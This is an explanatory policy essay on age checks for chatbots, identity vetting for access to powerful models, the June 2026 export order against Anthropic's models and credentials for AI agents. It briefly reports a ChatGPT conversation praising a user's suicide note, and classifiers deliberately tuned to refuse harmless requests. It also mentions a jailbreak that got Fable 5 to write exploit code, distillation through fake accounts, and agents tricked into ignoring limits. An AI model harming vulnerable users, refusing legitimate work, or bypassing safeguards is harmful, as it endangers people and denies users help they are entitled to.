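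In New York, until the attorney general's rules on methods apply, an operator may rely on self-declaration only when users say they are minors. A phone's signal of "13 to 15" would presumably be enough to put a user in the restricted version, but a signal of "18 and over" based on a typed birth date presumably wouldn't be enough to give an adult the full version. A signal that satisfies California may therefore be of little use in New York for unlocking the full product. Operators must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

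The act awkwardly defines the "covered minor" it protects as a user the operator actually knows to be a minor, while also requiring the operator to check whether users are minors. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from New York's main business lobby on an earlier version of the act, called this a contradiction. But the requirement to check is a separate condition, so an operator can't comply simply by not knowing which users are minors.

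The breadth of the twelve categories is a more serious problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The act exempts chatbots for research or technical assistance only if they cannot discuss anything else. Hochul described a narrower target at the signing, saying that minors would lose access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

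Colorado's chatbot law, which the governor signed in May 2026, requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), operators must take measures against sexually explicit content and emotional dependence, and must not encourage minors to use the service more. Eichen and Leong conclude from the attorney general's draft rules that largely the same estimation techniques will satisfy both Colorado and California. The duties in Colorado's chatbot law start on 1 January 2027, but its law on operating-system signals starts on 1 July 2028. For the eighteen months in between, chatbot companies must estimate ages without a state guarantee that phones will send them age signals.

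The strictest proposal is the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require reasonable age verification for every AI companion account and bar minors from using AI companions. Each violation could cost up to $250,000, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office.

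The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the GUARD Act since. The House passed its own package on children's online safety in June, and a Senate committee advanced four competing bills in August, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Like the app-store bills, the GUARD Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

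| Measure | Whose age must the company establish? | Is a typed adult age enough? | What minors get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Every user's, unless it protects all users as children | Yes, if it arrives as a phone's signal; no in a browser, under the proposed rules | A restricted chatbot with time limits and parental controls | Age duty starts 1 January 2027, most others 1 July 2027 |
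| New York S.9051-B | Everyone who is to get any of the twelve features | Presumably not | A chatbot without those features | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Every user's, by estimate | Depends on the attorney general's final rules | A chatbot with safeguards on sexual content and emotional dependence | Duties start 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act | Every AI companion account's | No | No AI companions | Awaiting a Senate vote |

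### What AI companies already do

Several companies acted before these laws required it, mostly after lawsuits. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18. OpenAI let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and be notified when the system detects acute distress. Meta introduced parental controls with daily time limits on its chatbots. EFF notes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and that Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18. An "under 13" signal would help those companies enforce their existing rules.

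Some companies also estimate age from behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the owner is active, patterns of use and the owner's stated age. ChatGPT applies its teenage settings to accounts that the model flags, and adults flagged by mistake can prove their age with a selfie.

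The California committee's survey of company measures gives no error rates, which makes it hard to compare such predictions with a declared age. To see why the rates matter, suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors, and that its model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. The service would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults, and the other ten minors would keep the adult version. The company could catch more of those ten by flagging accounts more readily, but it would then restrict more adults too.

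Age prediction and the device signal could make up for each other's weaknesses. The signal is available from the first day, and prediction may later reveal that the phone's recorded age is wrong. However, the age-signal act only modestly encourages companies to combine them. A probability score may not count as the "clear and convincing information" that overrides a signal. A cautious company might even decide it is legally safer not to look for contrary evidence.

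### Testing the case

The signal helps most when a parent enters the right age. In the Sacramento example, the mother enters the girl's real age, so from July 2027 the girl gets time limits, no long-term memory and no simulated romance. Without the signal, the app could ask the girl for her birth date just when she most wants to get in, and she could type any year. With it, the app relies on the mother's entry instead, as does every chatbot app the girl installs later.

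Device age signals would not have been enough in several of the harm cases, however. The attorneys general complained about conversations with "child-registered accounts", so at least some of the companies already had a child's age on record. For those children, limits on what a chatbot may say matter more than another source of age data. Three of the committee's eight cases involved adults, aged 18, 20 and 23, whom no age check would have protected. The 23-year-old, a Texan, died by suicide after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT praised his suicide note.

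A false age signal can leave a child worse off than no signal. If the Sacramento girl's phone sent no signal, Adam's Law would require the operator to make a reasonable determination of her age, which under the proposed rules could mean a face scan. She avoids that check if she claimed to be 19 at setup or inherited a phone still registered to her mother. The sponsors could reply that a child who lies at setup would also have lied to the chatbot, but that applies only to the old sign-up forms, not to the stricter checks that the signal replaces.

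The burden on adults depends heavily on the law. A Californian who uses an app only has to enter her birth date once, when she sets up her phone. A New Yorker who wants a chatbot that can express an opinion will have to prove her age with more than her word, though she must be offered either an alternative to government ID or a way to stay anonymous to the operator. The GUARD Act would require every user of an AI companion to verify their age. Civil-liberties groups say heavy penalties will make companies restrict minors even where the law doesn't require it, including minors who only want help with homework. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective age checks from social media and should instead promote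 parental controls and targeted safeguards. Adam's Law includes both, but applying them only to children requires knowing users' ages.

The lightest age check is the least reliable at protecting children, but checks strict enough to catch a determined 14-year-old would also apply to millions of adults. California's compromise is easiest to defend where the chatbot stays available and only changes how it behaves, because mistaking an adult for a child, or a child for an adult, then does limited damage. It is weakest for the teenagers who are most attached to a chatbot, because they have the strongest reason to get around the restrictions.

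These laws govern how a chatbot behaves towards minors, including whether it encourages them to hurt themselves or others, but they don't limit the underlying model's ability to write malicious software or explain laboratory work. They also don't restrict access to those abilities for users counted as 18 or over. An age bracket can't distinguish a security researcher from a criminal of the same age, so companies that want to restrict those abilities have to ask for more than an age.

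## The case for identity checks on the most capable models

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to fix her own software might type that, and so might a criminal who has stolen a bank's source code and is looking for a way in. Both get a list of flaws, and the model has no information about how either of them will use it.

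A company that knows nothing about the user has to judge each request from its text alone. It can train the model to refuse, and it can add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block whatever looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic made this safety margin much wider than at any earlier launch, though it expected the extra refusals to frustrate honest users.

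Supporters of identity checks want AI companies to consider the user as well as the request. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk of a cyber capability depends partly on who is using it, so a company can offer general models widely, with safeguards, and open riskier capabilities to people who accept stronger checks.

An example with invented numbers shows how vetting could help. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask a model to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and 100 of them are attackers. If the company can't tell their requests apart, it must either turn away 9,900 honest people or help 100 attackers. A vetting process that admits 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers would serve 8,910 honest applicants and 5 attackers. The argument depends heavily on the 5%, because one competent attacker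 can do a lot of damage. OpenAI's announcements don't include such a figure.

Identity checks also make it possible to punish attackers. If a company closes an anonymous attacker's account, the attacker can open another within minutes. Requiring a passport makes that harder, and the police would know whom to look for.

### Earlier proposals for cloud providers

The first proposals of this kind covered companies that rent out computers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposing that cloud providers identify customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced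 models.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, added a duty to report foreign customers who used American cloud services to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering both duties. Providers would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet addresses. The department hadn't finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reporting duty.

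A separate Biden rule would have put the weights of advanced models, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, on the government's list of controlled exports. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The government therefore had no general rule about who may use a powerful model when it wanted to restrict one a year later.

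Cloud providers usually can't see what their customers run, so they were never ideally placed to check for misuse of a finished model. That may be why AI companies run most of the existing checks themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking for ID from some organisations that use its API. Its current help page, *API Organization Verification*, describes two checks, and the company may require either or both. For a business, OpenAI asks for the legal name, address and registration number, and may compare them with official records and run compliance or risk screening. For an individual, it asks for an original government ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anyone who fails keeps their existing access.

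OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its access programme for security work, as a pilot in February 2026. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software for weaknesses without the source code. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

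A freelance security researcher who applies for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. Before starting the identity check, she must turn on OpenAI's strictest account-security setting and register a physical security key. The check, which OpenAI runs through Persona, includes government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers what she plans to do and how much she could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

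If OpenAI approves a user, two of its GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, will refuse fewer of their requests. The flagship, Astra, keeps its normal safeguards for Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users. An organisation that wants the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model needs a further approval and must connect from internet addresses it has registered. Even then, OpenAI's troubleshooting page warns, some requests will fail because the system judges them too risky or too ambiguous. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, though OpenAI can rarely confirm ownership or permission from a conversation.

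An identity check ties a real person to an account on one day, but a thief who steals her password the next month would inherit her approval. The security key reduces this risk because its private credential stays on the physical device, so a thief can't copy it or trick her into typing it into a fake website. A verified user could still lend the key to a colleague. OpenAI first announced stricter account security from 1 June 2026 for individuals using its most permissive models. It later gave individual members until 1 September to have a hardware-backed passkey, and its help page now gives existing members until 1 October. Members who turn off the security setting can lose access and may have to verify their identity again.

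Anthropic uses identity checks more selectively. It began them for some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Users need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Businesses also supply their registration details. Persona collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

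Neither company currently accepts a digital driving licence, so users can't verify themselves with a phone wallet that could prove one fact about them and hide the rest.

Anthropic has controlled access to its strongest cyber capabilities by choosing which organisations can use them. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. A freelancer can apply to OpenAI's Blue tier by herself, but to use Mythos 5 she would have needed to work for a partner. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and this control doesn't depend on knowing anyone's name.

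### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, a week before the two models came out, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Soon after the two models were released, the government learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

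An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that administration officials had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government's national-security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either of two models to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on technology that foreign militaries could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why these models needed restricting. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reprints the report by Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter.

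The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. It thought the order disproportionate for a product used by hundreds of millions of people but complied that night. It left its other models on but switched off the two covered by the order for every customer, including the Americans who were still allowed to use them.

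The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

### Why Anthropic couldn't bar only foreigners

Anthropic later said that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had been checking some users' ID for about two months, but checking everyone's would have solved only part of the problem.

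A passport or driving licence doesn't reliably show whether someone is a "foreign person" under the export rules, which roughly means somebody who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer with a green card could keep using Fable 5 despite her French passport. A colleague on a temporary work visa could not, though his California driving licence would look much like an American's. Anthropic would have had to collect immigration documents as well as passports, or trust what users told it.

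Anthropic would also have had to account for people who use Claude through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that a violation could occur if a foreign employee's request reached a controlled model through an internal tool or an automated agent. Anthropic generally can't identify a business customer's employees, let alone their nationalities, so only the business could have checked them.

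A company that already held reliable nationality records could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans, which is a fair argument for collecting such records. But the same records would have made it much easier to cut off everybody else, and the government would have faced fewer complaints at home. Part of the pressure to reverse the order came from American users. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, told officials that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

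### What brought the models back

The government relaxed the order in two steps. The first came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote again and dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He said he had weighed the risk of the technology reaching someone it shouldn't and found the safeguards appropriate. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Reuters counted more than 100 organisations on the list, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

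The second letter largely stopped sorting individuals by nationality. Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, so a foreign engineer at a listed bank could use it because the government trusted the bank, while an American at an unlisted company could not. Nobody had to send Anthropic a passport, because employers already knew who their staff were and could answer for them.

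On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, a follow-up to a Reuters report, Anthropic agreed in exchange to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and staff to help run the tests.

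Anthropic lists no identity or nationality check among these measures. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals in particular. Anthropic restored access to the model for people in the countries it serves, and the only published changes were to the safeguards and its cooperation with the government.

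This outcome weakens the case for nationality checks, at least for the problem that set off the order. A prompt that gets round Fable 5's safeguards would work for American criminals as well as foreign ones. Anthropic also tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 would have kept very little from them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, although it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

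The fix gives people who favour vetting a different argument. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Each such improvement makes the public model somewhat more annoying for honest programmers, and a trusted-access programme can spare at least some of them.

The government meanwhile extended its preference for lists of approved customers to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of them in late June at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these customers as vetted partners. OpenAI complained that such government reviews were not sustainable.

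### Fake accounts and copied models

Anthropic also has reason to want to know who its customers are, because a rival developer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic bars users in China, among other places, and forbids customers to build competing models this way. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

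Those figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude at work could plausibly send that many in a few months, so a per-account usage limit would have caught few of the fake accounts without also catching real customers. If identity checks let each person verify only one account, as OpenAI's do, someone who wants 24,000 accounts has to find 24,000 people willing to show their documents, or forge documents for that many. Either is much harder than collecting email addresses.

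The campaigns are weaker evidence for checks on businesses. Anthropic complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from barred regions were getting in through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Such a subsidiary can have a real registration number, a real address and a director with a valid passport, so it could pass an ordinary business check. A single corporate account with a large budget can also send as many questions as thousands of small ones. To catch the subsidiary, the AI company would have to find out who owns it, and often who owns the owner, as banks routinely do at considerable expense.

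Anthropic now considers ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that since 12 November 2026 the company's policy has excluded people and businesses in unsupported regions, as well as overseas companies controlled from them. The policy judges individuals by where they live, so a Chinese student in Toronto should be eligible. Some users nevertheless reported losing their accounts after verifying with Chinese passports, while others passed the same check and kept access. One said they were approved on 31 October and reviewed again on 12 November, after which their account was closed. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had published no totals. They do suggest that a company that asks for a passport to establish identity can easily end up treating it, or seeming to treat it, as evidence of where the person lives or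 whom they work for.

Distillation may also have given the government a legal argument. Anthropic warns that rivals can extract a model's abilities by questioning it, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue that letting a foreigner use the model therefore amounts to handing it over. The essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

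### Who decides, and who can appeal

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and giving them stronger versions of models. It asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what people refused the stronger versions can do about it.

In April, OpenAI set out good principles for deciding who gets access. It promised "clear, objective criteria and methods" and said it shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But some of its criteria, such as an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, require judgement. Some judgement is probably unavoidable, since ID doesn't prove a profession. OpenAI could still explain its decisions, but it mostly doesn't, and its support staff can't overturn a refusal or describe the checks behind it.

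That policy does the most harm when OpenAI itself is at fault. The company has acknowledged that it removed some people from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error, and it asked them to apply again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one of them says he had been approved for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and learned that he was now ineligible. Support told him that it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. OpenAI can reply that detailed reasons would teach attackers how to pass, and that refused applicants can still use the ordinary models. But the ordinary models help those applicants only as long as they are good enough for the work. Daybreak isn't available in some countries, and people there can't apply at all.

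Anthropic lets users appeal through a form. But when it chose its Glasswing partners, Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could use an unusually powerful defensive tool first, and the rest had to wait.

The government's decisions have been even harder to examine. The June executive order uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government may preview. Officials then work with the developer to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles set out when regulators may demand access to a model. A company can read those articles and argue that they don't apply to it, which is difficult to do with a classified threshold.

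The 12 June letter bypassed the usual safeguards. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access.

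It isn't clear that the department had the power to issue the order. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a few named countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to all foreigners. The rules on foreigners inside the United States cover the "release" of technology to them, but Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user receives answers, not the model's weights or code. Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

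Foreign users had the least say. A hospital in Lyon could lose access to Fable 5 on a Friday night because of a dispute between an American official and an American company. Passing an identity check would not have helped, because the ban was based on nationality. Before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. RUSI expects such cut-offs to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, which an American order can't switch off.

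Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to write a transparent process into law. Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on frontier models, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". When asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

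## The case for tying AI agents to identified people

When OpenAI or Anthropic checks a customer's ID, only that company learns who the customer is. If the customer then sends an AI agent to a shop, bank or dating site, the site's operator sees a browser filling in forms and clicking buttons. The agent could be acting for a 40-year-old, her 14-year-old daughter or a fraud ring.

Millions of people now have personal AI agents. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent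 at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in September 2025 because that assumption no longer holds. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists what a shop can't currently establish when an agent places an order: whether the user authorised the purchase, whether the order matches what she wanted, and who is responsible if it doesn't.

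The same problem arises where no money changes hands. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of deception in which an agent openly presents itself as an AI assistant for a user who does not exist. A seller on an auction site could use five such assistants to bid up the price. The site's operator might not object to AI assistants, but it would want to know that all five belong to the seller.

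### Identifiers, delegation and personhood

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several co-authors proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system should have its own identifier, as each Boeing 747 does. Two chat sessions with Claude, for example, would have different identifiers. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information about it. They thought identifiers were most warranted where a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

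An AI agent's identifier doesn't have to include a name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the link to a person or company as a separate step, called identity binding, in which somebody authenticates the person and then ties that identity to the agent. They compare this to number plates, which associate cars with drivers through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only when needed, such as for a lawsuit, much as internet providers can give police a subscriber's details in a criminal investigation. An identifier would also help if an agent split a harmful task among several sub-agents, because investigators could trace them all back to the original agent.

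Identifiers could also carry certificates, such as a statement that a person regularly reviews what the agent does. Chan and colleagues cite the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

A delegation credential specifies what an agent may do and for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes one built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent would present three signed digital tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and specifies what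 the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The third token can also include an address where services log what the agent did.

South and colleagues use the example of booking a holiday. Under their scheme, the booking site stores the user's card and enforces her spending limit. If she instead pasted her card number into a chat and asked the agent to stay within a budget, she would be relying on the agent to obey. They don't trust limits written in ordinary language, because a phrase such as "private emails" is ambiguous and an attacker can trick a model into ignoring it. An AI system would translate the user's wishes into exact rules, the user would approve them, and ordinary software would enforce them. If a malicious web page then fooled the agent, it still couldn't open a folder that the rules blocked.

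A personhood credential would leave out the user's name. In the scheme that Adler and colleagues describe, an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms. A holder could use the credential to vouch for an AI agent. If the agent caused harm and the holder failed to deal with it, the site could suspend the credential, and the holder couldn't simply come back with a new account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who wants to sue would still need to know who the user is.

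### What the web and payment companies have built

Some of these ideas now exist as working standards, though mostly for identifying companies and approving payments. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google propose that the operator of an agent publish a cryptographic key and sign each request the agent sends, so that a website can use the key to check that the request comes from that operator. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, took up the idea. Its September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), specifies where a website should look for the key. Such a signature might show a shop that a visitor is one of OpenAI's agents, but not which customer sent it.

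Payment companies have produced several overlapping schemes. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes another, describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, as a standard for checkout by agents. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-evident record of what a cardholder approved. Mastercard developed it with Google and released it as open source in March 2026.

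In April 2026 Google released a new version of AP2 and contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that the new version lets an agent pay while the user is away, for example to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines what a user has consented to, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and shops can check independently.

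Companies need a slightly different credential, since an agent may act for a firm through one of its employees. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from GLEIF, the foundation that runs a global system of company identifiers, proposes credentials that would prove an agent's identity, its delegated authority and its ties to an organisation.

The US government's work is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a project on the subject. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the project as covering agents that have access to businesses' systems, so it would do little directly for a shop dealing with a stranger's agent. The draft drew more than 600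 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by one of the draft's authors.

No single credential would be enough for a shop that sells something only adults may buy.

| Credential | Who vouches for it | What the shop learns | What the shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | The company that operates the agent | Which company's agent is visiting | Which customer sent it |
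| Delegation credential | The user | What the agent may do for her, and until when | Her age, unless the credential includes it |
| Payment mandate | The user, or an agent company that the shop trusts | What she agreed to buy and how she will pay | Whether she may legally buy it |
| Personhood credential | An issuer such as a government | That a real person stands behind the agent | Who she is and how old she is |
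| Proof of age | An issuer that has checked her age | That its holder is old enough | Whether its holder sent this agent |

### Buying a bottle of whisky through an agent

The largest services avoid the problem for now. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* excludes products that require ID verification, such as alcohol and tobacco, from its checkout for agents. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* bar alcohol, tobacco and nicotine products. But most of the technology for such a sale already exists.

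Suppose a 30-year-old American wants a particular whisky if the price falls below $50, and asks her agent to watch for it.

To prove her age, a user first needs a digital proof of age on her phone, from an issuer that has checked a document or an official record. Europe has the most developed model. *Annex A AV Profile*, the technical profile for the European Union's age-checking app, specifies how an issuer delivers a proof of age to the app and how the app presents it. Iain Corby of the AVPA explained in slides for a Federal Trade Commission workshop that the app receives a batch of tokens, which helps keep the user anonymous. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could let her show that she is over 21 without giving her birth date.

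**She signs a limited mandate.** The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate describes the whisky and the maximum price, and the payment mandate specifies the budget and the card. AP2 requires ordinary software, not an AI model, to show her these terms and collect her consent, so that the agent can't display one thing and get a signature on another. She approves with her fingerprint. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so other agents can't use them, and they should expire as soon as practical.

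**The agent presents the mandate.** Three days later, while she is asleep, the price drops to $48. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents. The agent signs a final version of each mandate for this one purchase. Both final versions contain a fingerprint of the cart, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents. The agent sends the payment mandates to her bank or wallet provider, which checks them against her limits and returns a payment token. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandates to the shop.

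**The shop checks the order and her age.** The shop's software confirms that the signatures are valid, that the cart is the one it signed, and that the whisky and the price fall within her limits. A 16-year-old could pass all of these checks. Brannon (2026), in the drinks-trade article *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, says that sellers therefore need two records, one showing that the buyer may legally buy alcohol and one showing that the agent followed her instructions.

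AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so they could add an age requirement to the mandate. Or the shop could ask the buyer to complete the check herself. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google published with several large retailers in January 2026, has a status that pauses an order and gives the buyer a link to the shop. When she woke up, she would follow the link and present her proof of age.

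The shop also needs to know that the same person proved their age and signed the mandate. Otherwise a 16-year-old could sign a mandate and borrow his mother's proof of age. Keeping the proof and the mandate on one phone, behind the same fingerprint, would make this harder. Zuluaga (2026) described an open-source tool along these lines in the programme for a September conference. It uses a phone's secure hardware to hold credentials such as age, and an AP2 mandate to record the user's intent. Support for the main commerce protocols was still planned.

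The courier's ID check doesn't depend on the agent. Brannon notes that UK law requires online sellers to verify the recipient's age at delivery, and that Louisiana requires an age check and a signature. If the 16-year-old answers the door, he shouldn't get the bottle, even if the paperwork for the order looks valid.

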